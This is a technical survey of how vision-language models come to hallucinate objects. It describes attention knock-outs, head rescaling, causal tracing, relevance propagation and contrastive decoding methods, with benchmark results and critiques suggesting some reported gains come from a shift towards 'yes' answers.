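A knock-out stops chosen tokens from attending to others. The researcher sets the score of each blocked connection to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero and increases the other weights so that they still sum to one. In the earlier softmax example, blocking the word "kettle" would raise the weights of the countertop and oven patches from 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.73 and 0.27.

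Qian and colleagues used knock-outs to develop AllPath, a method that treats hallucination as arising from several routes at once. Information can pass from the image straight to the output, from the image through the words of the question to the output, or from text to the output. They blocked attention to the image in two models, first from the output tokens and then from the question. The POPE figures are for the adversarial setting.

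| Model and blocked connection | POPE accuracy (%) | C_S (%) | C_I (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, output to image | 80.9 → 79.7 | 52.2 → 62.4 | 14.6 → 32.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, output to image | 80.5 → 80.9 | 43.4 → 78.4 | 13.5 → 48.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, question to image | 80.9 → 48.9 | – | – |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, question to image | 80.5 → 50.6 | – | – |

In LLaVA-1.5, blocking the output tokens lowered scores by only 1.2 to 1.9 points across the three POPE settings, but it more than doubled the share of false objects in captions. Blocking the question tokens reduced POPE accuracy to about chance. So for yes/no questions, these models seem to collect the visual evidence in the hidden states of the question's words and derive the answer from those states.

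When the output cannot attend to the image, accuracy barely changes. The image can then influence the answer only through text tokens, so those tokens must contain visual information. This complicates any attempt to remove spurious text pathways. If we cut every connection from the question "Is there a kettle?" to the answer, we would remove the expectation that kitchens have kettles, but also the evidence that this kitchen has none. The same connections carry both the direct and indirect effects that a causal graph separates.

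Even in the captions, about two thirds of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned were still in the image, perhaps because the model's representations of the prompt words already contained information about the image, or because common objects are easy to guess.

The model chooses a one-word answer at the last position of the prompt, so the POPE result is informative only if the block covers that position. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) blocked this position from the image in the newer Qwen3-VL-4B. Accuracy changed by −1.5 to +3.6 points on tasks that involved naming objects, locating them and describing their spatial relations.

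### What a model can do and what it normally does

A model that can answer without a route may still use that route normally, so a knock-out alone can't rule out its use. Salazar and colleagues tested for such use by patching, which means copying hidden states from one run into another. They took two images that call for different answers to the same question, such as a photograph and its mirror image when the question is whether a bowl is to the left or right of a sink. They ran the model on the first image but replaced the hidden states of the text tokens, at every layer, with those from a run on the second. The image tokens then supported "left" and the text tokens "right", so the answer showed which tokens the model used.

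| Task | Answers that followed the text tokens, simple shapes (%) | Same, photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0 | 3.3 |
| Spatial relations | 98.0 | 91.4 |
| Locating an object | 0 | 89.9 |

Qwen3-VL-4B normally named objects directly from the image tokens, but when the last position could not attend to the image, it switched to the text route and named them just as well. The researchers confirmed that this route was available by replacing the image with noise and inserting text-token states from a run with the real image. The model then named the object correctly in 100 percent of the synthetic cases and 82 percent of the photographs.

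The route also depended on the prompt. Listing the permitted answers made the text tokens matter for naming objects too, but paraphrasing the prompt without changing the task or answer format did not. The main findings also held for LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5-4B and larger Qwen3-VL models. None of the three tasks involved judging whether an object was present, so the results do not show which route a model normally uses on POPE.

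Blocking the text tokens from the image lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 35 points on spatial relations in photographs but by less than three on naming objects. Blocking the last position from the text tokens had little effect on any task. This may be because Salazar and colleagues left the formatting tokens of the prompt unblocked. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that image information flows into such tokens, including the marker that opens the model's turn.

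The words the model has already written can also carry evidence. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues studied this in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), using Qwen2.5-VL-32B and questions such as how many green objects are in one quarter of a picture. When the model answered immediately, blocking the answer tokens from attending to the image did not measurably lower accuracy, as long as the question tokens could attend to it. When the model reasoned step by step, the same block lowered accuracy on both synthetic scenes and photographs.

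The loss disappeared once the necessary colours were in the text, whether the researchers or the model had written them. In another test, the researchers swapped the image's keys and values for those of a picture with a different count. The swap shifted the model's answers towards the other picture's count before the model had written the colours, but not afterwards. An accurate sentence can therefore stand in for the image, and a false one presumably can too, which would help explain how early errors spread through a description.

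Osaka and colleagues gave the model the same first 64 tokens of an answer, then blocked the image. Accuracy fell from 87 to 81 percent if the question tokens had been able to attend to the image, and from 80 to 66 percent if they had not. So identical words can come with hidden states that contain different amounts of visual information. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) reports a related effect in tests of 14 models. The tokens of earlier questions about a scene passed on visual context that directed attention to the right objects for later questions.

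Osaka and colleagues warn that a knock-out with no loss does not prove the image is unused. Other routes may compensate, and individual answers can change in both directions while the average stays the same.

### How AllPath scores attention heads

To intervene on a route, AllPath first needs to find the attention heads that serve it. It gives each head two scores.

The text-to-text score measures how a head changes the probability of correct and false words. AllPath takes the hidden state before a layer, h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, and converts it into word probabilities as if it were the final one. It then adds the output of a single head, H⁽ˡ'ⁿ⁾, and repeats the calculation. For a word w, the difference is

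LPI(w) = log P(w | h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + H⁽ˡ'ⁿ⁾) − log P(w | h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

The score is the average for correct words minus the average for false ones:

S_T2T = mean LPI(correct words) − mean LPI(false words)

In an invented example, a kitchen has no kettle, and a head raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.40 to 0.50 and lowers that of "No" from 0.40 to 0.35. The LPI is about 0.22 for "Yes" and −0.13 for "No", so the head contributes −0.36 on this question. Heads with the lowest average scores favour hallucination. For captions, AllPath compares words for real objects with words for false ones.

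The image-to-text score uses attention weights at the first mention of each object, whether in the prompt or in the answer:

S_I2T = mean attention to the object's region (objects present) − mean attention to the whole image (objects absent)

An attention head scores well if it concentrates on an object that is in the image and attends little to the image when the object is missing. Qian and colleagues use only the first mention of each object because the model may produce later mentions from the text alone.

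Neither score isolates its route completely. The text-to-text score includes everything a head contributes to the current token, even if the head copied it from the image. The image-to-text score relies on attention weights, although *Interpreting Attention Heads* found that many image tokens with high weights are unnecessary for the transfer of information. On the other hand, the scores are cheap. They require one pass through the model for each example, whereas switching heads off one at a time requires a pass for every head. (The Fox method has its own test for risky heads.)

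The text-to-text ranking depended heavily on the format of the question. In LLaVA-1.5, the rankings from two yes/no datasets had a correlation of 0.82, and a yes/no dataset with different images gave 0.84. But the correlation between yes/no and multiple-choice questions was only 0.12, even with the same images and similar questions. In Qwen-VL-Chat it was 0.05, and between yes/no questions and captions it was about zero. The general term "hallucination heads" may therefore be misleading. Some of these heads may mainly help choose between "Yes" and "No", and have no comparable role when the options are letters.

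The heads that transfer image information to the prompt also differed from those that transfer it to the answer. Searching for image heads only while the model generates its answer would miss many that matter for yes/no questions.

### Scaling the heads

AllPath changes how much each head contributes to the output of attention:

H̃⁽ˡ⁾ = Σₙ λ⁽ˡ'ⁿ⁾ H⁽ˡ'ⁿ⁾

The factor λ is 2 for heads with the highest text-to-text or image-to-text scores, 0 for those with the lowest text-to-text scores, and 1 for all others. For short answers, AllPath selects the top 20 and bottom 20 text-to-text heads and the top 10 image-to-text heads, out of 1,024 in LLaVA-1.5. For captions in that model, these numbers are 40, 40 and 50. Qian and colleagues chose the heads using images that were not in the tests.

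| Test | LLaVA-1.5, before → after | Qwen-VL-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, adversarial: accuracy (%) | 80.9 → 82.8 | 80.5 → 82.4 |
| Multiple-choice POPE, adversarial: accuracy (%) | 64.4 → 69.7 | 52.5 → 62.6 |
| C_S (%) | 52.2 → 26.6 | 43.4 → 34.2 |
| C_I (%) | 14.6 → 7.2 | 13.5 → 9.0 |

Captions improved much more than answers to yes/no questions. On MME-Hall, LLaVA-1.5's total score rose from 540 to 600 with the heads chosen for POPE, although the unmodified model's score had a standard deviation of 40 points over three runs.

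Results from other methods support the idea that different formats use different routes. AD-HH, which suppresses heads that favour text, lowered LLaVA-1.5's C_S to 33.2 percent but left its accuracy on adversarial POPE at 80.9. VCD raised POPE accuracy slightly but made captions worse, with a C_S of 58.2 percent.

In the ablation on adversarial POPE, intervening on the image-to-text heads alone brought accuracy to 81.6 percent and on the text-to-text heads alone to 82.5, compared with 82.8 for both. The text-to-text heads therefore account for most of the gain. When Qian and colleagues reduced the harmful heads to 80 percent of their normal output instead of silencing them, accuracy was still 82.0 percent. The ablation has no condition with randomly chosen heads, which would show how much the gain depends on picking the right ones.

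In one failure, also involving a kitchen, LLaVA-1.5 captioned a photograph of a counter with a blender and added two bowls that were not there. When it added the bowls, the heads with the best image-to-text scores did not focus on the relevant area, while the heads with the worst text-to-text scores attended strongly to the word "blender". AllPath removed the bowls from the caption but introduced a cup that did not exist. Rescaling the heads could not help when neither route supplied the right information.

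### Causal tracing with noise

Causal tracing works in the opposite direction from a knock-out: it damages the input and looks for the parts of the network whose restoration repairs the answer. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, applied it to LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, using 500 COCO images and questions about objects that were present. Each test has three runs:

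1. The clean run uses the original image and records the probability of "yes".
2. The corrupted run adds Gaussian noise, a random change to every pixel, which lowers that probability.
3. The patched run keeps the noise but restores one component at one layer, for one group of tokens, from the clean run.

The recovery rate is the share of the lost probability that returns:

RR = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

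In a made-up example, noise lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.30, and patching raises it to 0.75. Patching recovers 0.45 of the lost 0.60, a recovery rate of 75 percent.

The researchers divided the tokens into seven groups: image tokens before, on and after the object; text tokens near the start of the question, in the object's name and near the end of the question; and the last token. Attention at the last token had a strong effect in the middle layers, and its weights on the object and the object's name rose sharply around layer 15 of 32. In the hidden states, the effect moved from the image tokens in roughly the first ten layers to the last token from about layer 18.

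This is compatible with the knock-out results, in which the output did not need to attend to the image, because attention at the last token can also gather visual information from the question's words. Restoring the whole attention output does not show which earlier tokens supplied that information.

Tracing with noise may find a route that the model uses only when the image is damaged. Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL could fall back on text tokens when the image was pure noise, even for tasks it normally solved from the image tokens. The correct answer to every question was also "yes", so the tracing shows how the model recognises a kettle in the image but doesn't explain how it comes to report a kettle that is absent.

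Li and colleagues turned the results into a method called Intermediate Representation Injection (IRI). It takes the last token's attention and feed-forward outputs from the middle layers with the highest recovery rates and adds them to later layers. For attention, with a⁽ˡ⁾ as the output at layer l, the rule is

ã⁽ˡ⁾ = a⁽ˡ⁾ + λ Σ_k RR_k a⁽ᵏ⁾

where k runs over the chosen earlier layers and λ sets the strength. The method then rescales the result to its original length. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on adversarial POPE rose from 79.0 to 85.2 percent, and its C_S fell from 52.8 to 34.6 percent without a loss of real objects.

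The ablation supports only the broad outline of the tracing. Restricting the method to the first ten layers removed the whole gain, and restricting it to the last ten removed most of it, so the middle layers seem to matter. But the exact recovery rates contributed less than a point of accuracy, which was still 84.4 percent when all the chosen layers had equal weight and 84.9 percent with attention alone.

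### Relevance propagation and LIME

Layer-wise relevance propagation requires neither damage nor a block. It starts with the logit of the chosen word and passes this amount backwards through the network, dividing it at each step according to how much each unit contributed. The basic rule for unit j in layer l is

Φ_j⁽ˡ⁾ = Σᵢ [ a_j W_ji / Σ_k a_k W_ki ] Φᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾

Here a_j is the activation of unit j, W_ji is the weight that connects it to unit i in the next layer, and Φ is relevance. If two units contribute 2 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 6, they receive 4 and 2. Under the method's conservation law, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so researchers can add up the relevance of the image tokens and of the text tokens and compare the two totals.

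The calculation goes all the way back to the input, so visual information that passes through the question's words still counts as coming from the image. Attention weights at the answer would not show this. But the totals do not show which route the information took, and they depend on conventions, such as the transformer version's rules of splitting relevance evenly between attention weights and values and passing it unchanged through normalisation layers. Relevance also describes only one run, so an intervention is needed to show that changing the parts with high relevance would change the answer.

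Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, found that image tokens received only about 10 percent of the relevance in LLaVA-1.5. This does not make the other 90 percent spurious, since the model needs the question to know what to look for. Their method, LIME, tries to raise the image's share. For each new token, it makes small changes to the keys and values in every layer, usually over seven steps, in order to minimise

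−(1/|P|) Σ_{i∈P} log sᵢ + λ KL(new predictions ‖ original predictions)

P is the set of image tokens (or audio tokens, in models that take sound), and sᵢ is the share of relevance that token i receives after a softmax over all tokens. The KL term measures how far the next-word predictions have moved from the original ones, and λ sets how strongly the method penalises this. LIME discards the changes before moving to the next token.

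In LLaVA-1.5, the image's share of relevance rose from 10 to 17 percent. The portion of that share on the object in question rose from 27 to 35 percent, although LIME had no information about the object's location. Average accuracy on POPE's COCO images rose from 79.8 to 87.9 percent. C_S fell from 52 to 42.7 percent, but the share of real objects mentioned in the captions also fell, from 75.2 to 72 percent.

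Allouche and Keshet also checked whether the shift in relevance causes the improvement. They kept the rest of the procedure the same and changed only which tokens gained or lost relevance:

| Change in relevance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2 |
| More for randomly chosen tokens | 83.4 |
| More for all image tokens (LIME) | 90.4 |
| Less for all image tokens | 82.7 |
| More for the object's region | 92.1 |
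| Less for the object's region | 79.8 |

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the direction of the change matters and a random change has no effect. But every question was about an object that was present, so a wrong answer is a "no". The test shows that increasing the image's relevance helps the model recognise real objects, but not whether it also prevents the model from reporting absent ones.

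### Results on newer models

AllPath and the causal tracing rely mainly on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, two models from 2023. The general finding that text tokens carry visual information has held up in Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but the benefits of the interventions have held up less well.

The published accuracy and F1 scores let us calculate how often a model answered "yes" about present objects and about absent ones in POPE's adversarial setting.

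| Method and model | Present objects given a "yes" (%), before → after | Absent objects given a "yes" (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AllPath, LLaVA-1.5 | 76 → 79 | 15 → 13 |
| IRI, LLaVA-1.5 | 73 → 79 | 15 → 9 |
| LIME, LLaVA-1.5 | 77 → 79 | 25 → 8 |
| AllPath, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 → 84 | 5 → 11 |
| AllPath, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76 → 86 | 5 → 14 |
| LIME, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73 → 76 | 4 → 6 |

All three methods reduced false "yes" answers in LLaVA-1.5, but AllPath more than doubled them in Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy still rose, by 1.1 points for the 7B model and 0.1 for the 72B model, because both models recognised more of the objects that were present. LIME had a similar but smaller effect. These newer models already tended to answer "no", and the interventions made them answer "yes" more often, which is not what one would expect from blocking a text shortcut.

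(As with CausalMM, LLaVA-1.5's recall under LIME varies between settings for no clear reason. By the same calculation, it is 87 percent in the popular setting and 79 percent in the adversarial one.)

The evidence from captions is more encouraging. IRI lowered C_S from 24.8 to 14.2 percent in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 37.2 to 30.7 percent in InternVL2-8B, but Li and colleagues do not report how many real objects the captions still mentioned. LIME lowered C_S from 25.6 to 21.2 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the model's captions mentioned slightly more real objects than before. Qian and colleagues tested AllPath's captions only on the two older models.

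### Misrouting between audio and video

In models that take both sound and video, one kind of evidence can also displace the other. Mi, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs*, give the example of a video that shows a cat while a duck quacks on the soundtrack. When asked about the sound, the model reports a meow. They call this error misrouting if the model answers correctly from the audio alone, since it could evidently use the right evidence but did not.

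Researchers have started to trace these routes with knock-outs, as in *From Senses to Decisions* (2026). *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) also uses knock-outs and reports that models often favour visual cues over sound. Mi and colleagues found errors in both directions in the 2025 models Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiniCPM-o-2.6.

Misrouting was measured by taking the questions that a model got wrong with both inputs and asking them again with only the relevant one. The model then answered correctly 53 to 74 percent of the time on CMM, a benchmark of such conflicts, and 32 to 46 percent of the time on another, AVHBench. These rates are hard to interpret because the questions have yes-or-no answers. Any change from a wrong answer is therefore a correction, and random guessing would correct half of them. The comparison also treats the model as a whole, so it does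 not identify a route inside the network.

Their correction method, CaRe, first asks the model, without the recording, whether the question requires audio, video or both. If the answer is only one of them, CaRe runs the question with that input alone. If the result differs from the original answer, it shifts the hidden state of the last prompt token in the final three layers:

h̃ = h_both + α (h_single − h_both)

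The strength α is greater when the model is more confident in its answer from the run with one input. On CMM, accuracy rose from 70.5 to 85.9 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 73.0 to 86.9 percent for MiniCPM-o-2.6. On AVHBench, the gains were 12.5 and 6.8 points.

When the two runs disagreed on AVHBench, CaRe was right 59 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 49 to 60 percent for simply taking the answer from the single input. Ignoring the second input is therefore a poor fix, even when that input is the likely source of the error. On Daily-Omni, a test of general questions about videos with sound, CaRe changed accuracy by half a point or less.

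## Comparing two runs of the model to subtract the effect of text

Tracing a route through the network requires access to its attention weights and hidden states, and the routes vary with the model and the question. Contrastive decoding avoids this tracing by running the model twice at each step, once normally and once with an input that researchers have degraded to give text more influence. They subtract part of the second prediction from the first, hoping to remove the language prior's contribution while keeping the image's.

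### The formula and two worked examples

The idea comes from text-only language models. Researchers ran a weak "amateur" model beside a stronger "expert" and suppressed the words that only the amateur preferred, as Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. In a VLM, the expert and the amateur are usually the same model with different inputs. The adjusted logit of each word is

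ℓ_adj = (1 + α) ℓ − α ℓ_degraded

where ℓ is the logit from the normal run, ℓ_degraded is the logit from the degraded run, and α sets the strength, often at 1. (HalTrapper uses this formula with a list of suspects as extra text, CausalMM does something similar with scrambled attention, and the Fox method also mixes two runs.)

Most versions add a plausibility rule, which keeps a word w only if the normal run finds it likely enough:

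p(w) ≥ β × (probability of the most likely word)

With the common setting β = 0.1, a word must be at least a tenth as probable as the most probable word, so its logit can be at most 2.3 lower.

This example uses the earlier kitchen with an oven, a sink, a refrigerator and a bowl. The table shows three candidates for the next word in each of two captions, with invented logits and α = 1.

| Caption so far | Next word | In the photograph? | Normal | Degraded | Adjusted |
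|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The kitchen has a bowl and a" | kettle | No | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| | sink | Yes | 2.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| | guitar | No | −1.0 | −7.0 | 5.0 |
| "The kitchen has an oven and a" | refrigerator | Yes | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| | lamp | No | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| | piano | No | −1.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 |

In the first caption, the normal run gives the false "kettle" a slightly higher probability than "sink". The degraded run gives "kettle" the same probability but "sink" a much lower one, so the subtraction puts "sink" ahead. It would also put "guitar" ahead of both, because the degraded run gives that word an even lower probability than the normal run does. The plausibility rule prevents this, since "guitar" is only about 2 percent as probable as "kettle" in the normal run.

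In the second caption, the subtraction replaces a real refrigerator with a lamp that isn't there. Kitchens usually have refrigerators, so the degraded run predicts one without help from the photograph, and subtracting that prediction lowers the refrigerator's score below the lamp's. The lamp could score highly if the vision encoder mistook a tap for one, because the formula favours words that the image made more likely, even if the model misread the image. Choosing answers by their total indirect effect had a similar weakness in the example of the half-hidden kettle.

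### A noised image or a misleading instruction

Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), from 2023, degrades the image by mixing it with random noise:

v′ = √ā · v + √(1 − ā) · ε

Here v is the original image, ε is Gaussian noise, and a smaller ā means more noise. The method assumes that a model with little visual detail relies on its language prior and on which objects usually appear together, so the noised run should give more probability to the objects that the model tends to hallucinate. The finger-skateboarding video fits this assumption, since blurring it made the false "yes" more likely.

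Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD), from 2024, leaves the image intact and adds a misleading instruction, such as "You are a confused object detector". The assumption is that this makes the model less certain how the text and the image fit together, which leads it to mention objects that aren't in the image. A related method, Self-Introspective Decoding (SID), keeps the whole text prompt but, after the early layers, drops all image tokens except those that received the least attention.

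All three methods seemed to work. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that InstructBLIP's accuracy on POPE's adversarial COCO questions was 75.8 percent with ordinary decoding, 79.6 percent with VCD and 80.9 percent with ICD. Ordinary decoding here meant sampling each word at random according to its probability, so a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 80 percent will still answer wrongly one time in five.

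### NoLan: no image

NoLan leaves the image out of the second run. Ren and colleagues assume that object hallucinations come mainly from the language model rather than the vision encoder. To test this, they took POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and used its encoder, CLIP, to compare each image with a phrase such as "A photo of a kettle". In 83 percent of cases, the comparison correctly determined whether the object was present.

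The published precision and recall suggest that this is not a case of the encoder working while the language model fails. They imply that the object was present in about 82 percent of these cases, so LLaVA's usual mistake was to miss a real object, and always answering "present" would have scored 82 percent. The actual hallucinations are the cases where the object was absent, and the CLIP test wrongly counted the object as present in about 85 percent of them.

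Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA's predictions with those of its language model given only the text. The average KL divergence between them was 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones. This difference would occur if text determined the wrong answers, but also if the object was small or unclear, because such an image would not change the prediction much.

The simpler version, NoLan-Base, sets α to 1. NoLan-Plus calculates α for each token:

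γ = ½ [KL(p ‖ p_text) + KL(p_text ‖ p)]

α = 0.8 × (tanh(1/γ) + 1)

p is the prediction with the image and p_text the prediction without it. Since tanh(1/γ) lies between 0 and 1, α lies between 0.8 and 1.6, and the subtraction is strongest where the image made the least difference. In practice, α may not vary much. The average divergences in the study would give about 1.59 for wrong answers and 1.45 for correct ones.

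NoLan has no plausibility rule. Compared with sampling, NoLan-Plus raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's COCO questions from 83.3 to 87.1 percent in the random setting and from 79.0 to 83.8 percent in the adversarial setting. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 76 to 68 percent.

### CRoPS: no image and less text

In a long caption, removing the image may not degrade the second run enough. Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026) found in *CRoPS* that the difference between LLaVA's predictions with and without the image shrinks as the caption grows, the same decline that Liu and colleagues measured. Subtracting one run from the other therefore has less and less effect.

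CRoPS therefore subtracts two degraded runs:

log p_adj = (1 + α₁ + α₂) log p − α₁ log p₁ − α₂ log p₂

The run that gives p₁ has all the text but only the least-attended image tokens, as in SID. The run that gives p₂ has no image and only the least-attended text tokens. Anand and colleagues describe this text selection inconsistently, but by their main definition it keeps ten tokens at the start of the caption and about 13 after 100 tokens. They set α₁ to 1 and let α₂ grow as e^(0.02t) − 1, where t is the position in the caption, so α₂ is zero at the start, about 1 at token 35 and 6.4 at token 100. They assume that irrelevant visual details cause most errors early in a caption and that text causes most of them later.

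Anand and colleagues point out that the second degraded run, unlike a run that only lacks the image, stays very different from the normal run throughout the caption. But this difference doesn't show that the run isolates the language prior, because a model given a dozen scattered words will make different predictions for many reasons, including that it no longer has the sentence it is supposed to continue.

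CRoPS nevertheless had the lowest C_S and C_I in Anand and colleagues' comparison, except that ClearSight, a method that adjusts attention, had a lower C_S on Qwen2-VL. ClearSight's C_S there was 13.5 percent, but its captions mentioned only 38.2 percent of the real objects. The comparison used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely words that together hold 90 percent of the probability.

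| Model | C_S (%), before → after | C_I (%), before → after | Real objects mentioned (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.0 → 39.5 | 17.0 → 10.2 | 75.0 → 76.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 37.4 → 33.2 | 8.9 → 8.1 | 66.3 → 66.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33.2 → 26.9 | 8.0 → 6.9 | 68.1 → 67.4 |

The captions did not lose many real objects, so the improvement did not come from leaving things out. The improvement was much smaller on the two newer models. On LLaVA-1.5, the method took about three times as long as sampling.

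The choice of text to remove also mattered. With a single degraded run, LLaVA-1.5's C_S was 45.4 percent when that run lacked only the image, 43.2 percent when it also lacked the most-attended text, and 50.7 percent when Anand and colleagues instead removed the same amount of text at random. Captions from the random-removal version also mentioned about three percentage points more of the real objects, which may explain part of the difference.

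### Decoding by Perturbation: reworded prompts

*Decoding by Perturbation* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the image and most of the text but changes the wording of the prompt. It assumes that a grounded answer should stay the same when the wording changes, and that a model is at risk of hallucinating if the change moves its attention to another part of the image.

At each step the method runs three altered prompts. It measures the model's uncertainty as 1/Σp², the effective number of candidate words, which is 2 if two words are equally likely. When uncertainty is fairly low, the method alters the prompts mildly, only weakening words for visual attributes. When uncertainty is high, it inserts words associated with the original ones, using an object detector to check that the new words don't name anything in the image.

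The method then makes two corrections. One compares the attention maps across prompts and separates regions with steady attention from regions where attention is low and unstable. It blurs each kind of region in turn, measures how the hidden state changes, and uses the differences to strengthen the influence of the steady regions and weaken that of the unstable ones. The other correction acts on the logits:

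z = z\* − 2 (ℓ_mean − ℓ)

Here z\* is the set of logits after the hidden-state correction and ℓ_mean is the average over the altered prompts. If the hidden-state correction changed nothing, z\* would equal ℓ, and this would be the usual formula with α = 2.

LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on adversarial POPE rose from 71.7 to 77.4 percent, and its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 59.4 to 49.0 percent, a difference of ten answers out of 96. The hallucination rate was 53.1 percent with only the logit correction and 55.2 percent with only the visual correction, so each seems to contribute.

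It is less clear that the altered prompts measure only sensitivity to wording, because replacing an object's name can change the question's meaning, and a grounded model should then change its answer. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that altered prompts can introduce new biases. They also expect the method to work poorly for prompts such as "Describe the image in detail", which have few specific words to change.

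### More "yes" answers

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that VCD, ICD and SID do not reduce hallucinations at all. Part of their argument concerns what the subtraction does to a yes/no question. If m is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", the formula becomes

m_adj = m + α (m − m_degraded)

When the degraded run leans towards "No" more than the normal run does, the correction pushes the answer towards "Yes".

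On the random COCO questions, where half the correct answers are "yes", LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" 39.2 percent of the time with the original images and 28.2 percent with noised ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that noise keeps the model from detecting objects without making it invent others. In one example, LLaVA incorrectly counted four uncut fruits in the original image, then three, two and none as the noise increased. With VCD, its answer for the original image was still four.

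They tested whether a push towards "Yes" could explain the gains by building two controls unrelated to hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. All the runs in this table use greedy decoding, and the last two columns are derived from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO | Accuracy, random (%) | Accuracy, adversarial (%) | Present objects given a "yes", adversarial (%) | Absent objects given a "yes", adversarial (%) |
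|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 83.6 | 76.2 | 9.0 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 81.9 | 85.0 | 21.2 |
| SID | 87.9 | 82.3 | 80.2 | 15.6 |
| Prompt that asks for "Yes" | 87.6 | 83.7 | 77.7 | 10.3 |
| Close answers become "Yes" | 89.6 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 16.5 |

VCD more than doubled the rate of false "yes" answers in the adversarial setting. It raised accuracy in the random setting only because LLaVA had been answering "no" too often, and changing the answer to "Yes" whenever the two options were nearly tied raised accuracy more than VCD did. On adversarial questions from GQA, another image dataset, the model already answered "yes" 54 percent of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3 percent and lowered accuracy from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

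Bendre and colleagues looked for the same effect inside LLaVA-1.5, using 9,000 COCO questions. Among the model's "yes" answers, they compared the correct ones with the roughly 260 false ones. A useful correction should lower m for the false answers without changing it for the correct ones.

| Method | Average change in m, false "yes" | Average change in m, correct "yes" | False "yes" answers pushed further towards "yes" (%) |
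|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5 |
| ICD | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7 |
| SID | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7 |

VCD's correction was nearly the same for both groups. ICD's correction was in the right direction but tiny compared with the typical margin of about 3.2. A probe could detect from the hidden states at layer 8 whether the object was present, so the model had the information a better correction would need. The degraded runs retained much of this information, so subtracting them largely cancelled it.

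Bendre and colleagues then replaced VCD's correction for each question with its average, a single constant. Accuracy rose to 86.5 percent, compared with 85.0 percent for VCD itself and 85.5 percent for greedy decoding. A constant contains no information about any particular image, so the variation in VCD's correction from question to question made the answers worse. The same replacement improved SID from 85.9 to 86.4 percent. The best possible constant reached 86.9 percent, but they chose it using the test questions, so that figure is slightly higher than it would be on new ones.

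### The plausibility rule and greedy decoding

The second part of the critique is that many of the reported gains are improvements over sampling, which the plausibility rule makes less random. Yin and colleagues give the example of an image without a mobile phone, for which LLaVA gives "No" a probability of 91.2 percent and "Yes" 8.8 percent, so sampling is wrong about one time in eleven. With β = 0.1, the rule excludes "Yes" because 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, and the model always answers this question correctly without comparing two runs.

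They tested the rule by itself, without any subtraction. These are LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracies on POPE's GQA questions, in percent.

| Decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.8 | 77.3 | 75.1 |
| Sampling with the plausibility rule only | 85.4 | 78.6 | 76.3 |
| Sampling with VCD | 86.6 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Greedy | 89.4 | 84.0 | 80.9 |

The rule accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain in the popular and adversarial settings and about half of it in the random setting. ICD had the same accuracy for this model as the rule alone, to one decimal place, in all six settings on COCO and a third dataset, A-OKVQA.

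The rule recovered less than a third of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding, because it has no effect when the two answers are almost equally likely. Yin and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they say that it turns sampling into greedy search. They also put its benefit at about 2.5 percent, although their GQA results show gains of 1.2 to 1.6 points. But the comparison with greedy decoding is even less favourable to VCD than their argument requires, since a single ordinary run that always picks the likelier answer beat VCD with sampling by three to five points.

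### Captions and random noise

Unlike POPE, captioning does not ask for a yes-or-no answer, so a shift towards "yes" cannot explain results on captions. Yin and colleagues added VCD to greedy decoding and found that LLaVA's C_S rose from 21.6 to 25.4 percent. Qian and colleagues also found that VCD made captions worse. Bendre and colleagues extended the test to two newer models, using 500 COCO images and much longer captions. The table gives C_S in percent.

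| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
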